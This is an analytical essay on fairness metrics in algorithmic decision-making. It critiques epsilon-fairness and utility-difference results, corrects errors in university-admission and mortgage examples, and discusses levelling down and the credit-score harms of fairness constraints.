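The total variation distance is 0.10, but both gaps in correct decisions are zero. Only the acceptance-gap term remains, so UD is (U₀₁ − U₁₀) × (−0.10). If a default costs the borrower $10,000 and every other outcome is worth $0, UD is $1,000. The protected group is worse off because more of its members receive loans they default on. UD grows in proportion to the cost of default, so it has no upper limit.

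The same idea repairs the proposition for every case. Each group's four probabilities add up to 1, so if the distributions differ at all, group 0 must have a larger share than group 1 in at least one cell. If the excess is g, and that cell has a utility of K ÷ g while the others have zero, then UD is K. The original proof covers the case where the cell contains people who are accepted and successful.

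However, both the original proof and the repaired one allow utilities that make no sense for a loan or a university place. Suppose the groups are identical except that the protected group has slightly more accepted applicants who repay and correspondingly fewer refused applicants who would have repaid. UD can then be positive only if people who would repay are better off when the bank refuses them. With any ordinary valuation of loans, the difference favours the protected group, however high the stakes. Fadina and Schmidt mention that one could use the absolute value of UD instead. This would avoid the problem, but a large value would no longer mean that the protected group was the disadvantaged one.

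### Choosing the stakes after the gap

The proposition also depends on choosing the utilities to fit a gap that is already set. If the utilities are fixed in advance, UD shrinks with the gap.

| Gap in accepted-and-successful people | Stake that makes UD $1,000 | UD if the stake stays at $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.0001 | $10,000,000 | $100 |
| 0.00001 | $100,000,000 | $10 |

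A real lender cannot choose the stakes in this way, because what a loan is worth to a borrower doesn't depend on the gap an auditor finds. Fadina and Schmidt acknowledge that the utilities in their proof are chosen in an "inconvenient way", and they expect practical applications to have "natural bounds".

The proposition therefore rules out a single positive tolerance that keeps the harm below a given amount in every use, but not a safe tolerance for a particular use. A gap of 0.01 may be trivial when a shop decides who gets a discount code but serious when a hospital decides who gets a transplant. This is a problem for software that applies the same default threshold to every data set, as several toolkits in the previous section do.

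### What "arbitrarily large" means without a unit

The word "large" raises a further difficulty. In decision theory, a utility function represents a person's preferences between gambles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, preferences that satisfy certain axioms determine this function only up to a positive affine transformation, so we can add a constant to every utility, or multiply every utility by a positive number, without changing the preferences they represent.

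Baumann and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by a positive number, does not affect whether two groups' expected utilities are exactly equal. Adding a constant also does not change UD, because each group's probabilities add up to 1. But multiplying the utilities by 100 multiplies UD by 100, so the bank's UD of 1,650 in dollars is 165,000 in cents. If the unit is not fixed, anyone can raise a positive UD above any K by rescaling the utilities, and the original proof does little more than this. For the result to be meaningful, we have to state K, or the tolerable disadvantage tau, in the same unit as the stakes.

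Money is one such unit, and health economics has another. Baumann and colleagues value the effects of a cancer drug in disability-adjusted life years, each of which is the loss of a year of full health. In their invented one-year example, a patient whom the drug cures without side effects scores 0, an untreated patient −0.4, and a treated patient with serious side effects −0.8. No classifier could make the groups' averages differ by more than 0.8 of a year, so UD cannot be arbitrarily large here.

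### Two limits on the utility difference

Once the stakes have a limit, so does UD. Fadina and Schmidt suppose that none of the three contrasts between utilities in their formula exceeds K in size, and that none of the three probability gaps exceeds epsilon. Each product is then at most epsilon × K, and UD, the sum of three such products, is at most

3 × ε × K.

The bank's largest contrast is $15,000 and its largest gap is 0.12, which gives a limit of $5,400. An auditor must use the largest of the three gaps, because the gap in acceptance rates, 0.03, would give a limit of $1,350, which is less than the actual UD of $1,650.

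A more general inequality from probability theory gives a second limit:

|UD| ≤ (highest utility − lowest utility) × total variation distance.

The proof starts by subtracting the lowest utility from all four, which doesn't change UD. The utilities now run from zero to the original range. UD would be largest if every cell with a bigger share in group 0 had the highest utility and every other cell had zero. Group 0's excess shares in those cells add up to the total variation distance. *To Split or Not to Split* (2020), a paper on using separate classifiers for different groups, states the inequality for functions that are never negative. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) relates total variation distance to a function's "maximal oscillation", which is its range.

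For the bank, this limit is 15,000 × 0.20, or $3,000, which is much closer to the true figure than $5,400. In the example with the $1,000,000 stake, suppose the lender refused the one extra person per 1,000 in group 1 who isn't accepted and successful. The total variation distance is then 0.001, and the general limit is exactly $1,000, while Fadina and Schmidt's is $3,000. For the cancer drug, a total variation distance of 0.001 would limit the difference in average health to 0.0008 of a year, or about seven hours.

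The general limit isn't always tighter. For example, a correct acceptance might have a utility of $2,000, a correct refusal or a wrong acceptance $1,000, and a wrong refusal nothing. If group 0 has one percentage point more of each kind of correct decision and two points fewer wrong refusals, UD is $30. Fadina and Schmidt's limit is also $30, but the general limit is 2,000 × 0.02, or $40. Neither limit can be more than three times the other, provided that K and epsilon are the largest contrast and gap actually present. An auditor who knows only upper limits for the stakes and gaps can calculate both and use the smaller, while one who knows all four utilities and both groups' tables can calculate UD directly.

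Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, set the tolerance on a ratio instead, requiring that no outcome be more than exp(ε) times as probable in one group as in another. They prove that the groups' expected utilities then differ by at most the same factor, for any utility function that is never negative. For instance, if a lender is three times as likely to approve white men as white women, white men's expected utility can be at most three times white women's. The proof works because expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. Both groups' sums use the same utilities, so increasing those utilities cannot raise the maximum ratio.

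Foulds and colleagues use utilities that depend only on the decision, but the argument also works for utilities that depend on both the decision and the true outcome. If 300 people per 1,000 in one group and 299 per 1,000 in the protected group are accepted and successful, the first group's expected utility is 0.33% higher, whether success is worth $1,000 or $1,000,000. If the rates were 1 per 1,000 and 0 per 1,000, the probability gap would still be 0.001 and UD would still be $1,000 when success is worth $1,000,000, but the protected group would get nothing.

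However, the guarantee depends on where zero is set on the utility scale, so adding the same constant to every utility can change the ratio of the averages. The bank's applicants can also lose money by defaulting, which makes one utility negative, so an auditor would have to add at least $5,000 to every utility before the guarantee applied. The ratio would then compare these adjusted figures rather than the applicants' actual gains.

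### When the groups value outcomes differently

All these limits on UD assume that an outcome is worth the same to everyone. Fadina and Schmidt acknowledge that utilities would depend on the group if the analysis took wealth into account, and leave this case to future research. Baumann and colleagues likewise mention separate utilities for each group as a possible extension, citing the economist Amartya Sen's explanation of why the same resources do not always give people the same real opportunities.

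Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) argue in *First-See-Then-Design* that when a lender or employer turns down a qualified applicant from a disadvantaged group, the refusal may harm that person much more because they often have fewer alternatives. They conclude that equal true positive rates do not guarantee that groups benefit equally.

In that case, even a tolerance of zero isn't enough. Suppose the bank's table for group 0 applies to both groups, so that every rate matches and the total variation distance is zero. Applicants who would have repaid but are refused make up 14% of each group. A refusal costs such a person $1,000 in group 0, where most can find another lender, and $6,000 in group 1, where few can. If all other utilities are the same in both groups, UD is 0.14 × $5,000, or $700.

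We can separate the two sources of disadvantage by writing U⁰ and U¹ for the groups' utilities and p⁰ and p¹ for their cell probabilities:

UD = Σ U⁰ × (p⁰ − p¹) + Σ p¹ × (U⁰ − U¹),

where each sum runs over the four cells. Bringing the probabilities closer together shrinks only the sum that contains p⁰ − p¹. The other sum depends on how differently the groups value the same results, and it can remain large when the decisions match perfectly. This is a more serious objection to epsilon-fairness than the central proposition, because no tolerance, however strict, can remove the disadvantage.

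Still, giving everyone the same utilities avoids two problems. With separate utilities, a constant added to one group's utilities no longer cancels. If people in group 1 were $50,000 poorer before they applied, and the auditor counted total wealth, UD would include that $50,000 even if the bank lent to nobody. The auditor would have to measure changes from each person's starting point instead. Also, if separate utilities were based on what people would pay to avoid a refusal, a refusal might appear to harm rich applicants more, simply because they can pay more. But shared utilities hide the extra harm a refusal does to people who can't borrow elsewhere.

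### How much of "maximally unfair" survives

With shared utilities, UD is at its maximum when everyone in the standard group gets the best of the four results and everyone in the protected group gets the worst. UD then equals the full range of utilities, and the total variation distance between the groups is 1. If that distance is at most epsilon, UD is at most epsilon times this maximum. A tolerance of 0.001 therefore limits UD to at most one-thousandth of the worst possible disadvantage, which isn't maximal unfairness but may still be too much when the stakes are very large.

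Fadina and Schmidt's own examples don't involve tiny gaps either. The share of people who are both accepted and successful differs between groups by 0.16 in their university case and 0.04 in their mortgage case. The revised paper concludes more cautiously that epsilon-fairness "may lead to misleading assessments of fairness", which is easier to defend.

The stronger phrase is much closer to the truth for criteria that compare single rates. Suppose a lender accepts everyone, and 99% of group 0 and 1% of group 1 would repay. The acceptance, true positive and false positive rates are all 1 in both groups, so the lender satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds with a tolerance of zero. If repaying is the best result and defaulting the worst, UD is 98% of its maximum.

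## Equal acceptance rates with unequal results: college admission and mortgages

Fadina and Schmidt apply their utility difference to two invented cases, a university and a mortgage lender. Each accepts 80% of both groups, so each satisfies demographic parity with a tolerance of zero. The protected group still does worse because fewer of its accepted members succeed. The arithmetic in the university case is correct, but it relies on some unsound assumptions. The mortgage case contains an error that reverses its practical advice.

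### A university that admits 80% of each group

In the standard group, 90% of admitted students complete their degree, compared with 70% in the protected group. A completed degree is worth $170,000, and any other result is worth nothing. Out of every 100 applicants, 72 in the standard group and 56 in the protected group are admitted and complete their degree. The average applicant therefore gains $122,400 in the standard group and $95,200 in the protected group, so UD is $27,200.

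Fadina and Schmidt then add a debt of $60,000 for students who don't complete college. In the standard group, 8 of every 100 applicants end up with this debt, compared with 24 in the protected group. UD rises to $36,800, which is the exact difference. The paper first presents this figure as a rough upper estimate based on its general limit, 3 × ε × K, but that limit is 3 × 0.16 × 230,000, or $110,400.

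Neither figure comes from the tiny gaps that the central proposition concerns. An auditor who compared the share of applicants who get in and complete, or the success rate among the accepted, would fail the university at a tolerance of 0.05. The university passes demographic parity only because acceptance rates leave out what happens to students after they enrol. At these stakes, a tolerance of 0.05 on the total variation distance between the joint distributions would keep UD below $8,500, or below $11,500 counting the debt.

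### Can admissions close the gap?

If the university admits everyone in the protected group and 70% of them complete, the group's average gain is $119,000, still $3,400 short of equality. (*The Unfairness of ε-Fairness*, the first version of the paper, put the shortfall at $500.) Closing the gap would require an admission rate of 103%, so Fadina and Schmidt conclude that the university has to raise the protected group's completion rate as well.

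This calculation assumes that the applicants the university used to refuse would complete as often as those it admitted. That would mean the algorithm cannot predict completion in the protected group, but according to the paper it has some ability to do so. If only half of the extra students completed, the shortfall would be $10,200. To close the gap, 80% of them would have to complete, a higher rate than among the students the algorithm had preferred. Debt also increases the shortfall. If each non-completer had $60,000 of debt, a shortfall of $16,600 would remain even if 70% of the extra students completed.

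The result changes if the number of places is fixed. Fadina and Schmidt consider 1,000 places for 1,250 applicants, 250 of them from the protected group, and report, without showing the calculation, that equality requires admitting about 97.3% of that group. If the university admits a share q₁ of the protected group, the remaining places are enough for a share 1 − 0.25q₁ of the standard group. Setting 0.9 × (1 − 0.25q₁) equal to 0.7 × q₁ gives q₁ = 0.973, which leaves places for 75.7% of the standard group.

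About 43 places move from the standard group to the protected group, and both groups end up with an average gain of about $115,800. The protected group's average rises by $20,600 per applicant and the standard group's falls by $6,600, so roughly a quarter of the gap closes because the standard group does worse. The university also produces about nine fewer graduates. It now fails the four-fifths rule because the standard group's acceptance rate is only 78% of the protected group's.

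Fadina and Schmidt suggest that the completion gap might arise because the algorithm forecasts a little less well for the protected group, possibly for lack of data. That cannot be the whole explanation. At least 72% of the standard group's applicants must be capable of completing, because 72 of every 100 do. If the protected group's applicants were equally capable, at least 72% of those admitted by lottery would complete, but the figure in the example is 70%. So unless the algorithm does worse than a lottery, the groups must differ in how likely their members are to complete, perhaps because of earlier schooling, money or the support they get at university. This strengthens the paper's case for working on completion itself.

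### Where the $170,000 comes from

*The Unfairness of ε-Fairness* takes the value of a completed degree from a study by the economist Douglas Webber. The paper subtracts the expected lifetime earnings of high-school graduates, about $1,420,000, from those of people with "some college", about $1,590,000. But in the working-paper version of *Are College Costs Worth it?*, Webber (2015) uses "some college" for people who attended college but did not get a four-year degree. The example therefore bases the value of success on a category that includes dropouts. The revised paper more cautiously calls the figure an illustrative calibration.

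Webber's figures also cast doubt on the values for failure. In the working paper, whose numbers differ somewhat from those Fadina and Schmidt cite, the median person with some college earns about $103,000 more over a lifetime than a high-school graduate, even after high college costs. Some people in this category may hold two-year degrees, so the figure is only a rough estimate for dropouts. Still, it suggests that many students who leave early gain something, but in the example they gain nothing or lose $60,000. A $60,000 debt is an extreme case, close to the 90th percentile of student borrowing. The average was $29,400, which would make UD $31,900.

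When acceptance rates are equal, UD depends only on how much better it is to complete college than to drop out. Webber's results don't determine that difference. The present value of attending college, depending on the subject, is $95,000 to $275,000 in the working paper and $85,000 to $300,000 in the journal version (Webber 2016). These averages account for the roughly 40% of students who don't graduate within six years, so graduates presumably gain more. The $27,200 is best treated as an illustration, since the true value could be higher or lower.

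### The mortgage case and its error

In the second case, an applicant has 90,000 in savings and needs a mortgage of 210,000 to buy a house for 300,000. (Fadina and Schmidt give no currency but have German law in mind, under which borrowers stay liable for the whole debt.) After ten years the house is worth 400,000. They subtract the initial 90,000 and give a borrower who repays a utility of 310,000. A borrower who defaults has to sell the house, for 250,000 on average, and has a utility of 160,000 after the same subtraction. An applicant the bank refuses saves 200,000 over the ten years, keeps the original 90,000 and pays 100,000 in rent, for a utility of 190,000.

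The bank accepts 80% of each group. Among those it accepts, 95% of the standard group and 90% of the protected group repay. So 76% of the standard group and 72% of the protected group get a mortgage and repay it. Repaying is worth 150,000 more than defaulting, so UD is 150,000 × (0.76 − 0.72), or 6,000.

Fadina and Schmidt assume that the bank cannot change default rates and look for an acceptance rate that would make the groups equal. They conclude, to their own surprise, that the bank should accept fewer people from the protected group, 60% instead of 80%. The equation as printed has −60,000 on one side where only −6,000 leads to this answer. That is a misprint, but the equation is also wrong in substance. If p is the protected group's acceptance rate and 90% of its borrowers repay, the utility difference is

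UD = 150,000 × (0.76 − 0.9p) − 30,000 × (0.8 − p).

The paper lets p vary in the second product but fixes the accepted-and-repaying share in the first at 0.72. At an acceptance rate of 60%, 72 of every 100 applicants would then repay a mortgage that only 60 of them received. The first version of the paper has the same mistake.

If the repayment rate stays at 90%, the protected group's average utility is 190,000 + 105,000p, so it rises with every additional mortgage. The standard group's average is 280,000.

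| Policy for the protected group | Accepted | Accepted and repaying | Average utility | UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same acceptance rate as the standard group | 80% | 72% | 274,000 | 6,000 |
| The paper's proposal, with 90% repaying | 60% | 54% | 253,000 | 27,000 |
| Refuse exactly the future defaulters | 72% | 72% | 276,400 | 3,600 |
| Accept more, with 90% repaying | 85.7% | 77.1% | 280,000 | 0 |

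The proposed cut would make the disadvantage more than four times as large. Even a bank that could foresee every default could not remove it by refusing loans. Eight of every 100 applicants would each be 30,000 better off, which would raise the group's average by only 2,400.

Accepting more people can close the gap, even if the additional borrowers are less reliable than the existing ones. If the bank accepted the whole protected group, the groups would be equal as long as 40% of the applicants it used to refuse repaid. A lender might well object to loans that are more likely to fail than not, but the paper argues that the bank itself risks little because it can recover most or all of the debt by selling the house.

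Fadina and Schmidt's other recommendation, to soften the consequences of default, partly works with their numbers. If defaulting borrowers could always sell for 300,000, UD would drop from 6,000 to 4,000. It would reach zero only if defaulting were as good as repaying.

### When refusal helps an applicant

The paper is right that some people would be better off without a mortgage. An applicant benefits from refusal if the chance of repaying is below

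(U₀ − U₀₁) ÷ (U₁₁ − U₀₁),

where U₀ is the utility of being refused. In the mortgage case this is 30,000 ÷ 150,000, or 20%. An applicant with a 50% chance of default would still be better off, on average, with the mortgage.

Only 10% of accepted borrowers in the protected group default, so if the bank's estimates are accurate, at most one in eight of them can have had a default risk of 80% or more, the level at which a loan stops benefiting the borrower. A bank that cuts its acceptance rate without singling out these people will mostly refuse applicants who would have gained from a loan. Random refusals would help the protected group only if the utility of default were below −890,000, and the paper sets it at 160,000.

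The break-even chance depends on the stakes. For the $10,000 loans in the previous section, where a default costs the borrower $5,000, it is one in three. For the university it is 26% if dropouts owe $60,000, and zero if they lose nothing.

Even the 20% figure depends on a doubtful calculation. Fadina and Schmidt subtract the initial savings of 90,000 from the wealth of people who get a mortgage, but not from the wealth of people who don't. The first two utilities therefore measure a gain over ten years, while the third measures final wealth. If all three measured the gain, refusal would be worth 100,000 instead of 190,000. Default would then be 60,000 better than refusal, so refusal would help nobody. The original UD of 6,000 would not change, because the bank refuses the same share of each group.

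The paper also sketches a more detailed model, in which a borrower's wealth X at the end of the term follows a normal distribution. This model has the same mismatch, but even if we leave it uncorrected, the model gives no reason to refuse anyone. In the paper's numerical example, a borrower who defaults sells a house worth 400,000 at a 20% discount and pays off 200,000, which gives a utility of X + 30,000. If refused, the same person has a utility of X − 10,000.

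These figures leave out eviction, a damaged credit record and the stress of losing a home, although Fadina and Schmidt describe default as having a "highly negative utility". An auditor could reasonably add these harms as costs. If the savings are counted consistently, the added costs would have to total 112,500 per default to bring the break-even chance back to 20%.

### Gaps in results among real students and borrowers

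The 20-point completion gap in the university case is smaller than the actual 25-point gap between white and Black students in the United States. According to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *An Update on the Racial Gap in Six-Year College Completion Rates* (2025), 69.0% of white students who entered American colleges in autumn 2019 completed within six years, compared with 44.0% of Black students, 50.5% of Hispanic students and 75.7% of Asian students. If every completion were worth $170,000, the gap between white and Black students would average $42,500 per entrant.

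That sum is only a rough guide, since the data count certificates and two-year degrees as completions. The figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Yearly Progress and Completion* (2025), which covers first-time students at two-year and four-year colleges and includes those who finish after a transfer. Another 9.0% of the 2019 entrants were still enrolled after six years. Others leave and come back later. Whitford reported that the number of returning students had grown for a second year, although nearly 38 million working-age Americans still had some college and no credential (*More Than a Million Stop-Outs Returned to School in 2024–25*, 2026). An auditor who counts everyone without a credential after six years as a failure will therefore misclassify some people, and may do so more often in one group than in the other.

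The data also can't show that any admissions rule is at fault. They combine colleges with very different entry requirements, and completion varies widely with students' circumstances. Among the 2019 entrants, 67.1% of full-time students completed within six years, compared with 34.1% of those who started part-time. The completion rate was 63.8% for students who started at 20 or younger and about 36% for older students, and it was much higher for students from richer neighbourhoods than for those from poorer ones. To assess a single college's rule, an auditor would need that college's own results for applicants with similar records.

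*A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, by Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American online platform issued in 2019. The platform's software made every decision without using race or gender. Lenders are not allowed to collect this information, so the platform estimated it from borrowers' names and, for race, also from where they lived. Black borrowers and men defaulted more often than other groups, and the lender lost a larger share of the money it had lent them. Fadina and Schmidt's mortgage example has the same pattern, with the protected group's borrowers defaulting more often.

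### What a gap in results says about the classifier

Economists have long used such gaps as evidence of discrimination, but they interpret them in the opposite way to UD. Under Gary Becker's "outcome test", a lender whose minority borrowers repay *more* often than its white borrowers appears to have held the minority borrowers to a higher standard. The university and mortgage cases have the opposite pattern, so the outcome test would suggest that the protected group got in more easily, whereas UD counts the pattern as a disadvantage to that group. The interpretations differ because UD compares how well the groups do, while the outcome test is used to infer what standard each group had to meet.

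The outcome test can also go wrong when a lender applies the same standard to everybody. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. If all the accepted borrowers in one group have a 95% chance, while half of those in the other have 95% and half have 85%, the repayment rates will be 95% and 90%, the same as in the mortgage case. The rates differ because they depend on how far borrowers are above the threshold, as well as on the threshold itself. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, give the example of a lender that approves anyone at least 50% likely to repay and ends up with repayment rates of 71% and 64%. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found that infra-marginality could produce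 misleading results in data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina.

Gaebler and Goel therefore combine success rates with acceptance rates. They prove that a group with a lower acceptance rate and a higher success rate among those accepted faced a stricter standard, provided that two conditions hold. First, the decision-maker must accept people whose estimated chance of success exceeds some threshold. Second, as the estimated chance of success rises, the share of people who belong to a given group must either only rise or only fall. Gaebler and Goel found that the second condition held approximately in data on lending, law-school applicants, defendants awaiting trial and police stops.

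The same reasoning applies when acceptance rates are equal, so under these conditions neither the university nor the mortgage lender can have held the protected group to a higher standard than the standard group. The university case may not meet the second condition, because Gaebler and Goel expect it to hold when accurate decisions are about equally difficult for both groups, but Fadina and Schmidt assume that forecasts are worse for the protected group. When forecasts are more accurate for one group than the other, even the combined test can give the wrong answer. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a lender applies the same 50% threshold to both groups. It accepts 50% of the first group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the second, of whom 67% repay, which looks like discrimination against the second group.

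A gap in results can also arise because the classifier's estimates are systematically wrong for one group. Coots and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing profits instead of default rates. A lender that estimates risk correctly and charges riskier borrowers more should earn similar returns from every group, even if some groups default more often. The platform earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, so its loans to Black borrowers and men should have been slightly more profitable.

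The researchers could not see the platform's risk scores, so they trained a model on the same information. This model underestimated Black borrowers' risk and overestimated women's. The researchers inferred that Black borrowers had received relatively favourable interest rates, even though more of them defaulted.

Adding race and gender to the model would correct these errors, but American fair-lending law forbids it. The correction would also tend to raise interest rates for Black borrowers. Those who repay would then be worse off, and a UD that showed Black borrowers at a disadvantage could grow even as the lender's estimates became more accurate.

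## When a smaller tolerance leaves people worse off

A tolerance limits the gap between two rates, but not their level. A lender that accepts 60% of the standard group and 50% of the protected group can close the gap by accepting 60% of both groups or 45% of both. Both policies satisfy demographic parity with a tolerance of zero, but with 1,000 applicants in each group, the second means 150 fewer loans for the standard group and 50 fewer for the protected group than the original policy. If a loan is good for whoever gets it, the original policy Pareto dominates the second, because the change makes at least one party worse off and nobody better off.

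Levelling down means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other group. It is an old problem for philosophers who value equality, and machine learning developers can level down without meaning to.

### Why developers level down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, trace the problem to how developers choose between models. The criterion doesn't set the level at which rates should be equal, so developers usually pick the most accurate model that satisfies it. Reversing the least certain predictions changes a group's rate and loses the least accuracy, since many of these predictions are wrong anyway. Reversing a few in each group tends to lose less accuracy than reversing many in one group, so the lower rate goes up and the higher rate comes down.

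The standard group's loss may do nothing for the protected group. Suppose the lender sets a separate cutoff for each group and accepts 56% of both. Only the tolerance prevents it from going back to accepting 60% of the standard group, which would benefit that group and earn the lender more while the protected group kept its 56%. This doesn't hold when the number of loans is fixed, because the lender can then give more loans to one group only by giving fewer to the other.

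A smaller tolerance can hurt both groups if the lender has to use the same cutoff for everyone, perhaps because the law forbids it to consider group membership. For example, a moderate cutoff might accept 60% of applicants from one group and 50% from the other, a strict one 30% and 27%, and a lenient one 90% and 87%. With a tolerance of 0.10, the lender can use the moderate cutoff. With a tolerance of 0.05, it must choose between the other two. If the lenient cutoff would lose money, it will choose the strict one, and both groups will get about half as many loans.

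Mittelstadt and colleagues found levelling down in two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They ran Fairlearn's introductory example on Adult, a standard data set for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, after allowing the model to be more complex. Equalising acceptance rates or true positive rates raised the rate for women and lowered it for men, while equalising true negative rates did the reverse. AI Fairness 360 also raised one group's rate and lowered the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a study of image classifiers by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most methods for achieving equal opportunity reduced the average true positive rate in every group.

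An auditor who sees only the gap cannot detect any of this, because a fall from 0.10 to zero could mean that both groups ended up at 60% or that both ended up at 45%. Publishing each group's rate before and after the change would show which had happened.

### Tightening the tolerance step by step

Hu and Chen asked what happens to each group as a developer gradually lowers epsilon. They studied a support vector machine, a classifier that gives each person a score, θ·x + b, and accepts those whose score is positive. Here x stands for the person's features, and training chooses the weights θ and the constant b. The true outcome y is coded as +1 or −1, and z is 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for everyone else. Training solves this problem:

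minimise ½‖θ‖² + C × Σ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ(θ·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every person i,

and |(1/n) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)(θ·xᵢ + b)| ≤ ε.

Each person's score should be at least 1 away from zero on the correct side, and ξ measures how far it falls short. C sets how much reducing these shortfalls matters relative to keeping the weights small. The last line is the fairness constraint, where n is the number of people and z̄ is the protected group's share of them. A group's welfare is its acceptance rate.

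Hu and Chen compare outcomes for three parties: the two groups and the learner, meaning whoever trains the classifier and wants a low loss (the quantity that training minimises). Their first result, on weak domination, is that whenever the constraint affects the solution, the developer can tighten it slightly without changing anyone's decision. The classifier then meets a smaller epsilon, but the learner's loss rises and neither group gains. Their second result is that a tighter constraint is sometimes strictly worse, because it also takes an acceptance away from one of the groups. They conclude that always preferring the lower epsilon violates the Pareto principle, a basic rule of welfare economics that a planner should not choose a Pareto-dominated option.

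Hu and Chen's strict result is weaker than their paper's summary suggests. In the proof, one person loses an acceptance under the stricter criterion and the other group is unaffected, yet they write that a stricter criterion can make every party worse off.

The proof also contains a mistake. It uses a number μ for each person, which is zero if the person is safely on the correct side and C if the person falls short of the required distance. Hu and Chen treat everyone with μ = C as wrongly classified, and assume that a decision changes when someone enters or leaves this set. But the set also includes people who are on the correct side by less than 1, and Hu and Chen note in their appendix that such a shortfall need not be an error. A decision changes only when the score passes through zero, and a person who enters or leaves the set has a score of exactly +1 or −1, on the correct side, so their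 decision stays the same.

The first result holds with a small correction. Scores change continuously with epsilon, so unless someone's score is exactly zero, a small enough tightening changes no decisions and still raises the loss. This is enough for the conclusion about the Pareto principle if the learner's loss counts as somebody's welfare. Strict domination is still possible, because a tighter constraint could push one accepted person's score below zero and leave all other decisions unchanged, but the proof doesn't establish when this happens.

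Hu and Chen tested their method on the Adult data, with women and men as the two groups and a prediction of high income as the favourable decision. The constraint had no effect until epsilon fell to about 0.175. Below that, women generally received more favourable decisions as epsilon fell and men received fewer, but neither trend was steady. At some points, tightening the constraint reduced both groups' welfare. Hu and Chen suggest that someone concerned with welfare might prefer an epsilon of about 0.045 to about 0.015.

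The published procedure for calculating group welfare also counts everyone with μ = C as wrongly classified, so an accepted person with a score of 0.5 and a good true outcome would count as refused. If Hu and Chen used it to draw these curves, the curves don't show exact acceptance rates.

### What this epsilon measures

The constraint does not limit the gap in acceptance rates. It limits the covariance between group membership and score, which equals

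(protected group's share) × (standard group's share) × (difference in average score).

Hu and Chen use this substitute, from earlier work by Zafar and colleagues, because limits on the rates themselves make the training problem much harder to solve. For two groups of equal size, an epsilon of 0.175 allows their average scores to differ by 0.7, which could correspond to almost any gap in acceptance rates. Suppose 90% of one group score 0.1 and the rest score −0.9, while 90% of the other group score −0.1 and the rest score 0.9. Both averages are zero, so the classifier passes with an epsilon of zero, although it accepts 90% of the first group and 10% of the second.

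A lower epsilon can therefore come with a wider gap in acceptance rates. If tightening the constraint takes one acceptance from the group with the lower acceptance rate and changes nothing else, the gap grows. This is a good reason to distrust the substitute, but it isn't an objection to a tolerance on acceptance rates. If the other group loses the acceptance instead, the gap shrinks, and the change is clearly levelling down.

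The Pareto principle is also usually applied to individuals, whereas Hu and Chen compare group averages. Both groups' acceptance rates can fall even if the new classifier accepts a few people the old one rejected. Those people are better off, so the old classifier does not Pareto dominate the new one person by person.

### More loans and lower credit scores

Hu and Chen count every acceptance as a gain, but a loan can harm a borrower who defaults. A smaller tolerance can therefore also do harm by making a lender accept too many people. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how one round of lending changes a group's average credit score. In the model, a borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default, and a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged.

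The lender accepts applicants from the highest score down. The first borrowers are likely to repay, so the group's average score initially rises with its acceptance rate. Each additional borrower is less likely to repay, so the average eventually peaks and then falls. Liu and colleagues call the graph of average score against acceptance rate the outcome curve. They call it active harm when the acceptance rate is so high that the average ends up lower than if the lender had lent to nobody, and relative harm when the average ends up lower than if the lender had maximised its profit.

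Suppose, as in Liu and colleagues' simulation, that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 150. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan makes money only on borrowers with a chance above 80%, so it will stop lending before its loans start to lower the group's average. They prove that maximising profit never causes active harm as long as the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to make money than the borrower needs to raise their expected score.

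A tolerance can push the bank past that point. In an invented example, the protected group consists of five equal bands, whose members have repayment chances of 90%, 70%, 60%, 40% and 20%. In the standard group, 80% of applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 60% chance. Without a fairness constraint, the bank accepts 20% of the protected group and 80% of the standard group. If the protected group is 18% of the population, the bank would rather meet a limit on the acceptance gap by lending more to this group than by giving up profitable loans to the much larger standard group.

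| Tolerance on acceptance rates | Protected group's acceptance rate | Average change in the group's credit score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 or more | 20% | +10.5 |
| 0.40 | 40% | +12.0 |
| 0.30 | 50% | +10.5 |
| 0.20 | 60% | +9.0 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 0 |
| 0 | 80% | −3.0 |

Lowering the tolerance from 0.60 to 0.40 helps the protected group. Below 0.30, the group does worse than it would with no constraint, and at zero its average score falls. An auditor who looked only at the acceptance gap would see steady improvement down the table.

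Liu and colleagues prove that exact demographic parity can cause this kind of harm when the protected group is a small enough part of the population, because the bank's losses on loans to that group then have little effect on its total profit. Equal opportunity can lead to excessive lending for the same reason. Neither criterion is always safer, since in some populations demographic parity lowers the average score and equal opportunity raises it, and in others the reverse happens.

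Equal opportunity can instead reduce lending to the protected group. This happens if a profit-maximising bank accepts a smaller share of the protected group overall but a larger share of those who would repay. The bank in the first section accepts 37% of the protected group and 40% of the standard group, with true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.72 respectively. If these decisions maximise its profit, exact equal opportunity would lead it to refuse some people in the protected group who would have repaid. Demographic parity cannot reduce lending to the protected group in this situation.

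### The credit-score simulation

Liu and colleagues then simulated lending to Black and white borrowers, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Black people made up 18% of the simulated population. The data show how often people with a given score fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next 18 to 24 months. Liu and colleagues assumed the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150.

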